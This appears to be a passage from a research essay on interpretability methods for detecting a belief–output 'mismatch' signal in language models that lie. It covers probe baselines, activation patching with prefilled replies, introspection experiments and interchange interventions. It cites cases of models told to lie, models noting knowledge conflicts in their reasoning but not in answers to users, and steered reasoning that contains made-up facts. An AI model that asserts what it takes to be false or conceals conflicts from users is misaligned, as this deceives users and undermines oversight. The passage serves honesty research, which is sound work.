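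Decoding often succeeds, whichever method the experimenter uses. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) looked for concepts involved in arithmetic and decoded 1,445 of 1,620 candidates (89%). Most pairs of concepts had subspaces that aligned more closely than expected by chance, partly because the concepts' values depend on the same digits. The paper concludes that probe accuracy alone is not evidence of structure specific to one concept.

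### XORs of arbitrary features

The XOR of belief and output is not a linear function of the two separate features, so decoding it with a linear probe seems to be stronger evidence of a mismatch feature. In January 2024, Marks tried to refute the idea that language models linearly represent XORs of features they have no reason to combine, but the experiments supported it. *Compressed Computation* tries to explain this finding. Here, "represent" means only that a linear probe can classify the XOR accurately, whether or not the model uses it.

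The main experiment used LLaMA-2-13B and statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained probes on the layer-14 activations at the final full stop. A probe could decode the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word *not*" almost perfectly, though this quantity has no obvious use. The XOR was still there after Marks subtracted the average activation from the negated and unnegated statements separately, so that a linear probe could no longer tell them apart. Marks got similar results with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

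It is unclear how general this is. In a preliminary attempt with a different model, another researcher combined the Alice and Bob labels with the sentiment of product reviews and got at most about 75% accuracy on the XOR. A probe can do as well by computing OR from the separate features.

To test whether any large nonlinear network would contain such directions by chance, Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights. Probes could still decode "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled network, but they could not decode the XOR of the two above the 75% baseline. So decoding the XOR depends on something the model learned, though the model may not compute the XOR itself.

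The decodable XOR could still be a by-product. A trained model has many features that are useful for other reasons, and some of them may be slightly more active when "Alice" and "not" occur together. A probe can add up these weak signals. Marks considered this explanation the most likely, without much confidence. Another possible explanation is interference between computations. If some attention heads help to carry both features, the model may store "Alice" slightly differently in sentences with "not". If that difference is a vector **δ**, the interaction formula gives **w** = ±**δ**/4, so a probe can read the XOR from this small, systematic difference.

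The other possibility is that models compute XORs because they are useful. Adding "not" to a statement flips its truth value, which is an XOR, so a model might routinely combine features with negation. Early layers might also compute many combinations before there is enough information to determine which ones later layers will need. Neither idea explains why a model would combine "true" with "banana" in particular, although the second would allow it.

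*Compressed Computation* adds some support for the by-product explanation. It describes a small network trained to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, only three of which were active at a time. Every neuron contributed to every output. For any two inputs, the neurons fell into four classes by how they responded, and a weighted sum of the classes could reproduce any truth table, including XOR, which the network was never trained to compute. Freezing the first layer at random values gave a similar pattern. This seems hard to reconcile with Marks's shuffled LLaMA, where the XOR disappeared, but that model has many layers of noise, while the small network has one layer and clean inputs.

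Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about neurons that respond to combinations of variables. One theory is that these neurons exist so that simple readouts can extract nonlinear functions. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) argues that energy efficiency can produce them even when no task needs such a function. It also points out that if an animal tracks three objects whose positions are statistically related and the experimenter knows about only two, a neuron that encodes the third will appear to respond to a mixture of the other two. Similarly, an unlabelled variable in a language model would look like mismatch if it happened to follow the product of belief and output.

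### A baseline of meaningless XORs

If XOR directions were as strong as the features they combine, ordinary probes should fail badly when one of those features changes. A probe for feature *a* trained only where *b* is false learns a mixture of the *a* and *a* XOR *b* directions, because the two features are identical on those data. Where *b* is true, they have opposite values, so the two parts of the probe counteract each other. If the directions are orthogonal, with strength *s* for *a* and *t* for *a* XOR *b*, a difference-of-means probe separates the classes in proportion to *s*² + *t*² in training and *s*² − *t*² where *b* is true. With equal strengths, the probe would be at chance where *b* is true.

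Marks's truth probe did not fail in this way. It was trained on Alice's statements and also worked on Bob's, though probes transferred less well from unnegated to negated statements. It probably avoided the failure because the XOR directions are weaker. "Not" appeared along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third (principal components are the directions of greatest variation), while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onward. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation*, reading an XOR takes weights as large as 13.3, compared with 4 for a single input, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights would usually read the single input instead.

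The probe's accuracy on mismatch should therefore be compared with its accuracy on meaningless XORs. The experimenter can add arbitrary binary labels to the same prompts, such as which of two names introduces the speaker or which of two irrelevant words appears, and balance them against belief and output. The experimenter then trains the same kind of probe, with the same layer, token and number of examples, to decode belief XOR name, output XOR name and name XOR word. If accuracy on these is as high as on mismatch, decoding mismatch is little evidence about whether the model represents it for any purpose.

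When every probe scores near 100%, the strength of the directions is a better comparison than accuracy. One measure is the length of **w** relative to **u** and **v**, after allowing for noise in the interaction formula's estimate. The arbitrary features used as a baseline should be about as strong as belief and output, since stronger features may well interfere more. A mismatch direction clearly stronger than this baseline would be a much better candidate, but the model might still not use it.

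### When a prompt contradicts stored knowledge

Researchers have decoded a related kind of conflict, in which a passage in the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, first asked Llama3-8B questions without a passage to find out which answers it had memorised. They then asked the same questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted the memorised answer. They trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using activations at the last token, before the model answered. The probe performed at chance in the earliest layers, improved from around layer 8, and peaked at about 90% accuracy at layers 13 and 14. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would follow its memory or the passage, peaked later, around layer 16.

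Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects the conflict and then selects which source to use. The order of the layers fits this account, but it doesn't show that the later selection depends on the earlier signal. It is also uncertain whether the first probe detects a relation between the passage and the memorised answer. Their main dataset, NQ-Swap, creates contradictions by replacing the correct answer in a passage with another name of the same type, as *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) explains. The memorised answer always agrees with the original passage and conflicts with the altered one, so the probe could be detecting the alteration rather than the conflict. A wrong name may make a passage look odd even to a reader who doesn't know the answer.

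One check would be to run the probe on altered passages about questions the model can't answer from memory. A probe for odd passages should still activate there, but a conflict probe should not. A better check would keep the passage fixed and change what the model has learned. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on biographies of invented people, and the same technique could produce two copies of a model that have learned different universities for one person. A single passage would then match what one copy learned and contradict what the other learned.

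Even a genuine relation might be a by-product, because the model may become less certain when memory and passage favour different answers, and the probe could be detecting that uncertainty. Pham and colleagues found something like this when they trained models on contradictory biographies. In GPT-2 XL, the model trained on contradictions grew steadily more confident through the middle layers, just like a model trained without them, and became uncertain only from layer 40 of 48. Pham and colleagues found no evidence of one circuit that handles conflicts in general, and separate circuits may hold the competing facts.

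Later work has mostly confirmed that conflict is decodable but has not settled what role it plays. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) reran Zhao and colleagues' method on the same model and reached about 80% at layer 13. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied passages that contradict one another rather than the model's memory. They sorted the conflicts into six types, including misinformation and outdated facts, and report that the types emerge at different depths and have different geometry. That pattern would be surprising if the model represented every disagreement with a single variable.

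The most relevant causal follow-up, *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found a single direction that shifts a model between answering from memory and answering from the passage. The direction worked across datasets and kinds of fact. Lou, Hu and colleagues interpret it as a general preference for external knowledge rather than a mechanism specific to conflicts. So a direction found in conflict data can control how the model resolves a conflict without representing that the conflict exists.

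Models also often fail to mention conflicts. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. Google's Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Zhao and colleagues probed different models, but the result suggests that a model may not report a conflict even when a probe can find it.

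### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

Tiwari and colleagues tested directly whether the features behind a successful probe affect what a model says. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false. Their probe, an existing truth direction, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20. The probe was therefore closer to a belief feature than to a mismatch feature, but the method would work for either.

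They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. One ranking used |*w·dᵢ*|, the alignment between the probe's weight vector *w* and the feature's direction. The other used the size of the effect that a small change in the feature would have on the model's answer margin, logit(True) − logit(False), averaged over the data. A logit is the score that the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but the overlap is still small, and the rank correlation across all the features was only 0.10.

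Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features by subtracting each feature's contribution *fᵢdᵢ* from the activations. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's reading more, by 24% against 5% for the shared ones. When they chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

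An intervention can also change answers by damaging the model, so the researchers checked that it still replied with "True" or "False", which it did every time. This check is fairly weak, because a model that answered "False" to everything would pass. Removing the 16 shared features took away 5.7% of the length of the activation vector on average. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe took away 13.9% but flipped fewer answers, so the larger effect of the shared features wasn't due to a larger disturbance.

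In a run with 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and 4 flipped the other way. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so there were few "False" answers to flip. Even so, about 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with about 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that roughly 74 flips made a correct answer wrong and 16 did the reverse. Tiwari and colleagues accept that they gained some control over the output but did not restore honesty. The shared features seem to favour the answer "True", and removing them pushes the model towards "False" whatever the facts. The 40.3% baseline is also odd for a study of lying, since a model that obeyed the instruction to lie would have been wrong nearly every time.

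The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect the model's answers. Intervening on 16 features chosen by their contribution to the probe's reading, which depends on their strength as well as their alignment, flipped 17.6%. The features ranked highest by the gradient alone flipped 5.4%, no better than those ranked by alignment. Picking features from the geometry of the probe's weights failed, and the experimenters could discover that only by intervening.

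For a candidate mismatch feature, the margin to track would come from the model's report, such as the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits after "Is that true, as far as you know?" Removing a real mismatch feature should make "yes" more likely after both false denials and false affirmations. But removing a feature that simply favours "no" would have the same effect, much as the shared features favoured "True". Also asking "Is that false, as far as you know?" would distinguish the two, because removing a real mismatch feature should then make "no" more likely.

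## Changing the belief while the output is held fixed

Removing a candidate feature can show that a model's report depends on it, but not what the feature responds to. A mismatch feature should respond when the model's belief changes and its words stay the same, and whether the feature's activation rises or falls should depend on those words. An experimenter can test this by writing the model's reply in advance and then changing the relevant belief.

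### The procedure

Suppose that a user asks whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and that the model represents this as true. The test has six steps:

1. Prefill the reply, for example "Yes, it was above 5%", so that every run contains the same tokens.
2. Find a source run with the opposite belief. One option is the same question about a country whose rate the model takes to be below 5%. The two questions should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up, and the reply should not name the country.
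3. Patch the base run by copying the belief from the source run at positions before the reply.
4. Read the candidate feature while the model processes the reply, for instance at its last token.
5. Ask "Is that true, as far as you know?" and record the report.
6. Repeat all of this with a reply that denies the proposition, such as "No, it was below 5%".

A transformer computes each token's activations from that token and earlier ones only, so the patch can affect the activations on the reply and the later report. The prefill fixes the words of the reply, so a change in the candidate feature can't be due to the model giving a different reply.

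Copying whole activation vectors in step 3 would also copy the identity of the other country. If **v** is a unit vector in the direction of the belief feature, a narrower patch is *h*′ = *h* + (**v**·*h*_source − **v**·*h*)**v**. This replaces the value of the belief and leaves everything perpendicular to **v** unchanged. The patch works only if later layers read the belief from **v**, and the results of Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a good probe doesn't guarantee this.

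Patching a single belief does work in some models. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied transformers that predict the behaviour of interacting agents. It replaced their representations of the agents' beliefs, one factor at a time, with those from a different sequence. The patched model predicted the next token of the other sequence almost as well as the unpatched model predicted the next token of its own sequence.

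The patch may need to cover many tokens and layers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) patched beliefs in models that recommend flights by changing the activations at the token carrying the user's feedback and at the next 32 tokens, in eight layers. Patching a single layer or only four tokens changed few recommendations. *VERS* (2026) ran 789 answers through a model twice with identical tokens, once with a steering vector added at the paragraph breaks and once without. The edited states changed the later tokens very little.

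If the candidate feature's activation doesn't change, the patch may have been too weak. The experimenter can check this by applying the same patch without the prefill and letting the model answer freely. If that answer still puts the rate above 5%, the patch has not changed the belief in any way that matters for the test.

The belief may also reach the report by more than one route. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studied how a suggestion in the prompt affects a model, using fixed responses to make the effects easier to see. It patched the tokens of the question and the filler tokens in the response. Patching the question had the larger effect in a DeepSeek model, while patching the filler tokens had the larger effect in a Gemma model. Patching only the question in the Gemma model would have missed much of the effect.

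The timing of the patch can show when the model compares its belief with its output. If the patch starts before the reply, the model processes the reply with the new belief. If it starts only after the reply, the activations on the reply keep their old values, including any mismatch variable computed there. If the model's report changes even with a late patch, this suggests that the model makes the comparison only when asked. The haggis experiment by G. and Lindsey gave this result for plans.

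### The sign should reverse

This test patches the belief from true to false while holding each of the two replies fixed. With the affirming reply, belief and output agree before the patch and disagree after it, so the mismatch feature should switch on. With the denying reply, they disagree before the patch and agree after it, so the feature should switch off.

| Candidate is really a | Reply affirms | Reply denies |
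|---|---|---|
| belief feature | falls | falls |
| output feature | stays still | stays still |
| mismatch feature | rises | falls |

Real candidates can be mixtures. Any quantity with one value in each of the four cells can be written as *k* + β*b* + γ*o* + δ*m*, where *b*, *o* and *m* are belief, output and mismatch, coded ±1 as before. Moving *b* from +1 to −1 changes it by *D*_affirm = −2β + 2δ under the affirming reply and by *D*_deny = −2β − 2δ under the denying one. It follows that

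δ = (*D*_affirm − *D*_deny)/4 and β = −(*D*_affirm + *D*_deny)/4.

With only the affirming reply, the experimenter learns δ − β but not δ or β separately. A rise of 1 could come from a pure mismatch feature with δ = 0.5 or from a pure belief feature with β = −0.5, which represents "the model takes this to be false". The experimenter can distinguish them by also testing the denying reply, where the mismatch feature falls by 1 and the belief feature again rises by 1.

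The same calculation works for the report, but the experimenter should use the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits rather than the probability of "yes". If the model already rejects a false reply with 99% probability, that probability can barely rise, which could hide a change on one side.

If the report reverses, that rules out separate readouts but not a bundle. If the candidate feature reverses, it carries information about the relation between belief and output, but the report may still depend on a different pathway. Activation swaps test whether the effect passes through the candidate (mediation).

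A feature for false sentences would also reverse, because the patch changes whether the model takes the reply to be false. Repeating the test with the same sentence quoted in the user's turn should distinguish this feature from a mismatch feature, as quoting did in the design of the data.

The comparison does remove one common side effect. A patch might make the model generally less confident, and so more willing to take back what it has said. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered a model's confidence just after it had proposed an answer. Raising confidence made the model less able to recover from a wrong answer, and lowering it made recovery slightly more likely. A loss of confidence should push the report towards "no" under both replies, so it adds the same amount to *D*_affirm and *D*_deny and cancels out of δ.

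The closest existing work on factual belief covers only half of this design. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined when models retract their own wrong answers. Its probing and steering experiments suggest that internal belief causally influences retraction, with models failing to retract answers they internally take to be correct. But in every case the model had presented the answer as correct, as in the affirming reply, so a report that depended on the belief alone would give the same result. Testing the other half would require prefilling replies that reject the answer and checking that the same change in belief has the opposite effect.

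### Fixed words do not fix the plan

The prefill fixes what the transcript contains, but the model may still have planned something else. Before replying, it has already computed which words are likely to come next, and its plan can extend further. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight open-ended requests, such as a request to think of a food. The chat model's answers concentrated on far fewer topics than those of the base model (the version before chat training). G. and Lindsey take this as evidence that the chat model commits to a topic before it writes anything.

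A patch to the belief usually changes the plan as well. If an honest model comes to represent the poverty claim as false, it will plan to deny the claim. The prefilled "Yes, it was above 5%" then conflicts with both the belief and the plan. Let *p* be +1 if the model plans to affirm and −1 if it plans to deny. The conflict between plan and text is −*p·o*. For an honest model *p* = *b*, so −*p·o* equals *m*, and a feature tracking either conflict would show the same sign reversal.

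An instruction to lie separates a belief–output mismatch from a conflict between plan and text, provided that the model plans to obey. The plan is then the opposite of the belief, so *p* = −*b* and the conflict becomes −*m*. The experimenter can run the whole procedure once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to lie. A mismatch should give the same signs both times, but a conflict should give opposite signs.

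Models don't always follow instructions, so it is better to measure the planned answer than to assume it. The simplest measure is the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No" at the last token before the reply, with and without the patch. This can miss a planned answer that begins with a neutral word. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studied answers that models had committed to before writing out their reasoning, and steered them towards "yes" or "no". When steering produced a wrong answer, the written reasoning sometimes contained made-up facts or did not support the conclusion. A probe for such commitments could detect a planned answer that isn't apparent from the first word. It would need the same balancing as any other probe, since the planned answer and the belief agree in most honest data.

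The experimenter can also try to clamp the plan, which means holding it fixed while changing the belief. One way is to patch the belief and then restore the plan's original value at the tokens just before the reply, in every layer after the patch. Patching the belief at a position where the model has not yet formed a plan isn't enough, because the model would still use the new belief when it formed its plan later. In the flight experiments of *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, for example, probes could decode the belief at the feedback token but could decode the choice there only at chance.

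Another option is to build a patch that doesn't affect the plan in the first place. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) steered belief states, which contain a subspace for predicting the next token, so any effect might have come from that subspace. The paper therefore also steered beliefs along a direction that preserves the prediction, and reports that this still had a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

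In the poverty example, let **g** be the gradient of the "Yes"–"No" logit difference with respect to the activations, and let **Δ** be the change the patch makes to them. Replacing **Δ** with **Δ** − (**g**·**Δ**/‖**g**‖²)**g** removes the part that would change the first word, at least for small changes. If most of **Δ** lies along **g**, little of the patch will remain, so a null result will be weak evidence.

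If clamping works, the patched model represents the poverty claim as false but still plans to affirm it, and the prefill affirms it too. This is what a planned lie would look like. A feature that stays off here but turns on when the plan is not clamped was tracking the conflict between plan and text.

### The mirror test

The mirror test changes the output and keeps the belief fixed. Replacing "Yes, it was above 5%" with "No, it was below 5%" should switch the mismatch feature on if the model represents the claim as true, and off if it represents the claim as false. An output feature changes in the same direction in both cases, and a belief feature does not change.

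It may seem that this gives a second, independent estimate of δ, but if the experimenter reuses the same four runs, it doesn't. Write *f*(*b*,*o*) for the candidate's value. Both tests calculate

4δ = *f*(−1,+1) − *f*(+1,+1) + *f*(+1,−1) − *f*(−1,−1),

and differ only in the order in which they take the differences. The mirror test does give the output component γ, which the belief patch alone cannot.

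Setting the belief with ordinary prompts rather than a patch provides a separate check. The experimenter would use two questions, one for each belief, and change only the words of the reply. Because the experimenter edits no activations, an artefact of patching can't explain the result. But the replies differ in wording, and perhaps in how natural they sound, whereas the patching test compares identical replies. A candidate that gives a similar δ in both versions is much more convincing than one that passes only one of them.

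### Lindsey's prefill experiment

An experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, has much the same form but concerns intention. A user showed the model a sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking loudly, and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread". The user then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident.

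Lindsey then tried to make the model's activations look as if it had been thinking of the word all along. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. Adding this vector to the activations at the sentence's tokens, before the prefilled answer, often led the model to accept the word as its own. The model also made up a reason why the word had occurred to it. In one case it called its own explanation bizarre and took the claim back.

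To measure the effect, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentence and word and calculated the apology rate, the share of trials in which the model called the word unintended. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A trial in which the model first claimed the word and then retreated did not count as an apology. Lindsey tested five injection strengths at layers spread through the network and added several controls:

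- In one set of trials there was no injection, to give a baseline.
- In another, Lindsey injected a different random word into the sentence. If any disturbance made models more willing to accept a prefill, this would lower the apology rate too.
- Lindsey also injected the matching word after the prefill, on the tokens of the follow-up question. If the vector simply made the model favourable to bread, the timing should not matter.
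- Finally, the model had to copy out the sentence under the same kind of injection, to check that the vector had not just overwritten the text.

In Claude Opus 4.1, injecting the matching word before the prefill lowered the apology rate within a limited range of layers, but injecting it afterwards had no similar effect. The most effective layer was slightly past the middle of the network. The layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts, about two-thirds of the way through, was not effective here, and Lindsey suggests that the two results depend on different mechanisms.

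Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions of the models tested, although many others showed some. The smaller reductions are less certain because Lindsey reported each model's largest reduction across all layers and strengths. With 50 trials, a rate can have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, and the best of many noisy results will tend to be above zero even if the injection does nothing. However, Lindsey measured each reduction against whichever baseline had the lower apology rate, no injection or a random word, which makes the comparison stricter.

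The random-word control also provides part of the sign reversal. The same vector changes the report when it matches the prefilled word but not when it doesn't, so the effect depends on a relation between vector and word. But the prefilled words were almost never ones the model would have chosen, so the injection could only remove a mismatch. To complete the reversal, the experimenter would have to create a mismatch by letting the model choose its own word, then inject the vector for a different word and see whether the model disowns its choice.

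G. and Lindsey later did this with topics. In one case, the model chose a food freely, and they then swapped in the stored user tokens from a request about haggis. For all eight topics, such swaps made the model wrongly report a prefill from at least one starting point. Swaps that began at the first token of the answer did so for only five topics.

Neither experiment changed a factual belief. Both concern what the model was going to say, and a model that lies deliberately still says what it was going to say. A model could therefore have the mechanism that Lindsey found without having an internal signal that its assertion conflicts with what it takes to be true.

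### Stored intention or recomputation

Even for intention, the result has two possible explanations. The model might retrieve a stored record of what it was about to output, or it might recompute from the sentence what it would have output and compare that with the word in the transcript. Lindsey describes these as the ends of a spectrum, because the model could use any stage between the raw text and the finished intention.

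The model seems unlikely to have recomputed its answer from the raw text alone, because "bread" is still an odd response to a sentence about a clock, and Opus 4.1 could still copy the sentences at moderate injection strengths within a range of layers. But it might have recomputed its answer from its interpretation of the sentence. Lindsey injected the vector into the sentence tokens, so the model may have interpreted the sentence as related to bread. "Bread" would then be a reasonable answer, even without any record of an intention.

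The haggis experiment has the same gap. The user's tokens may store the model's plan, but they also contain the request. After the swap, the model has in effect been asked to describe haggis, and "Haggis is" would be an obvious way to begin, so it could have reached the right verdict by recomputing its answer.

G. and Lindsey did rule out a different shortcut, in which the model detects an unexpected opening from its representation of surprise. They split the effect of the swap into the part inside the subspace of the surprise and entropy representations and the part outside it. Adding only the inside part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the outside part reproduced the full effect.

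A more selective patch could separate storage from recomputation. It would change only the activations at the last token before the reply, where the plan is ready but the sentence is not yet written. This should be enough to change the model's report if the report draws on a stored intention, but should have little effect if the model recomputes the answer from the sentence. The reverse patch would leave the stored plan unchanged and alter the model's reading of the sentence only after the reply, which should affect only a model that recomputes. The plan and the sentence may be hard to isolate in practice, since the last token before the reply probably carries some information about the sentence too.

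Recomputation is also a problem for factual beliefs. When a user asks "Is that true, as far as you know?", the model may look up the poverty rate again instead of using the belief the experimenter patched earlier. The report would then follow the original belief, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that mismatch has no effect on the report. Patching the belief again while the model processes the follow-up question would test whether recomputation explains the result.

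### Style and preference in prefilled replies

A model may reject a prefilled reply because the style doesn't match its own or because it disagrees with the content. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues wrote prefills that argued for or against a model's stable preference, and had other models rephrase them without changing the argument. They then measured detection, which is whether the model said, when asked, that some of the text was not its own, and resistance, which is whether it moved away from the position in the prefill.

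In Claude Opus 4.5, another model's style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, and a conflict with Opus's own preference multiplied them by 1.7. A conflict with its preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while style had little or no effect after adjusting for differences between questions. All eight models showed this pattern for resistance, but not all of them showed the pattern for detection. In Google's Gemini 3 Flash, style had no measurable effect on detection, and a conflict with the model's preference multiplied the odds by 3.7.

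Opus 4.5 showed one of the two responses without the other in 32 to 40% of trials, depending on the kind of prefill. An experimenter who asks only "Did you write that?" could therefore miss a conflict that appears when the model next states its position. Both responses seem worth recording, especially since preference is closer to belief than style is.

The wording of the question also affects detection. For one kind of prefill that argued against Opus 4.5's preference, letting the model reason before answering raised balanced detection accuracy (the average of its accuracy on tampered and untampered text) from 72% to 96%. Asking it plainly whether it had written every word lowered accuracy. The cues it cited included its usual style, contradictions between its turns, and claims to have tasted food. In tests with transcripts of coding agents, it also cited hidden formatting tags that the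 testing software had left in the text.

When the experimenter patches the belief, the reply stays the same, so its style alone can't explain a change in the report. Style can still hide a change if it makes the model reject the reply every time. In the mirror test, the reply changes, so a difference in style between the affirming and denying versions could be mistaken for an effect of the output. The two replies should therefore have the same author, preferably the model itself, and differ in as few words as possible.

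Wang and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results can't show whether one mismatch variable contributes to both responses. However, the different patterns make it doubtful that a single variable controls both.

### When the model compares text with text

Lindsey proposes that attention heads called concordance heads check a word against an intention. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. How strongly it attends to an earlier token depends on a score *h*_qᵀ*Wh*_k, where *h*_q and *h*_k are the activations at the current and the earlier token and *W* is a learned matrix. The score multiplies features at one position by features at the other, so a head can compute a product such as *b·o* directly, which a linear readout can't do.

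Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described such heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asked whether bananas are yellow, concordance heads attended from "yellow" to "banana", and the model answered "Yes". When the question used "red", discordance heads attended to "banana" instead, and the model answered "No". Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' input was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No", and the scaled output of a single head could do the same.

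Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The knowledge that bananas are yellow seems to lie partly in *W*, which gives the pair "banana" and "yellow" a high score. The same heads also seemed to check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, a feature for numbers five apart interacted with the "5", and again there was no clear sign that the model had calculated 23.

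In a case like this, the model can recognise a false statement without first representing the true answer, so there may be no belief at an earlier position to patch. The heads also worked on statements in the user's question, so they don't by themselves show that a model checks its own assertions.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found an even simpler check in four small open models. They asked the models to judge whether solutions to word problems were valid. In one problem, Jane's apples come to 5 + 8 = 13. Some solutions contained an error in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples") and others in the final sentence. The models' accuracy at detecting these errors ranged from about 60% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 99% for its mathematical version.

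The circuits relied on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which attend strongly when the digits in the sum match those in the final sentence. These results alone therefore don't show that the models calculated 13 and compared it with what was written. If both places contained the same error ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"), the heads did not detect it. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on such problems was only 12%, although all four models gave the right sum every time when completing the equation themselves.

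Two interventions on Qwen-2.5-1.5B support this explanation. In the first, the researchers replaced the activations of six consistency heads with those from a prompt where only the sum was wrong, and the model began to detect the repeated error. They compared this with replacing the activations of six randomly chosen heads. A probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had already checked the solution, so the model could not use the sum in the check. In the second intervention, the researchers added the layer 22 activations at the sum back in at layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with no marked loss on errors in the sum alone.

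A test for belief–output mismatch could fail in the same way. Suppose the prompt includes a briefing that puts the poverty rate at 11.4%, and the model then writes in a leaflet that the rate was below 5%. A head that compares the two figures would respond to the lie. It might even pass the sign-reversal test, because patching the briefing's tokens also changes one of the figures it compares. The access-flag game that Jayabahu used carries the same risk when the prompt states the secret bit.

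The safest remedy is to leave the fact out of the prompt and rely on what the model learned in training. Another is to put a false figure of 4% in the briefing and have the model's reply repeat it. Comparing the reply with the briefing should then give a match, while comparing it with the model's belief should give a mismatch. The experimenter would first have to check that the model still believes the true rate is above 5% after reading the briefing, since otherwise its belief would match the false figure too.

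## Swapping the candidate between runs to see what it carries

An activation swap tests what a candidate feature's value does to the rest of the network, whereas patching a belief shows only what changes the candidate. The swap copies the candidate's value from a source run into a base run to see whether the base run then ends in the report that fits the source.

The candidate may be one direction or a subspace of several. Let the rows of a matrix *A* be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. If *h*_base and *h*_source are the activations at the same layer and token in the two runs, the swap replaces *h*_base with

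*h*′ = *h*_base + *A*ᵀ*A*(*h*_source − *h*_base).

This extends the narrow patch for a belief direction to several directions at once. *A*ᵀ*A* picks out the part of a vector that lies in the candidate. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the same operation to study grammar.

In the poverty example, the swap should happen on the tokens of the reply, before the user asks "Is that true, as far as you know?" Swapping a feature that stored the answer "no" would also reverse the report, even if the feature didn't represent mismatch. But activations on the reply can't depend on a question the user hasn't asked yet.

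### What each hypothesis predicts

To get a prediction from a hypothesis, the experimenter writes it as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each from the others. Let *b* and *o* be the belief and output in the base run, and *b*′ and *o*′ those in the source run. With each coded as 0 or 1, *b* XOR *o* is 1 for a mismatch, and a report of 1 means that the model admits a conflict when asked. In an ordinary run, all the models below give the report *b* XOR *o*. They disagree about what the candidate is, so only a swap can separate them:

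- If the candidate is a mismatch variable, later layers take the report from it, and the report becomes *b*′ XOR *o*′.
- If it is a belief feature, later layers compare the source's belief with the base's output, which gives *b*′ XOR *o*.
- If it is an output feature, they compare the base's belief with the source's output, which gives *b* XOR *o*′.
- If it is a bundle, the swap replaces both belief and output, and the report becomes *b*′ XOR *o*′.
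- If later layers ignore the candidate, the report stays at *b* XOR *o*.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the report that a particular causal model predicts. The measure assumes that the unmodified network reports correctly. A network that keeps lying when asked about its lie is therefore a poor subject for this test.

### The sixteen pairs

Four kinds of base run and four kinds of source run make sixteen pairs, and the table gives the predicted report for each. The mismatch column holds for every kind of base run, and each other column holds for two kinds.

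| Source run | Mismatch variable or bundle | Belief feature, base affirms | Belief feature, base denies | Output feature, base believes | Output feature, base disbelieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| believes, affirms | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| believes, denies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| disbelieves, affirms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| disbelieves, denies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

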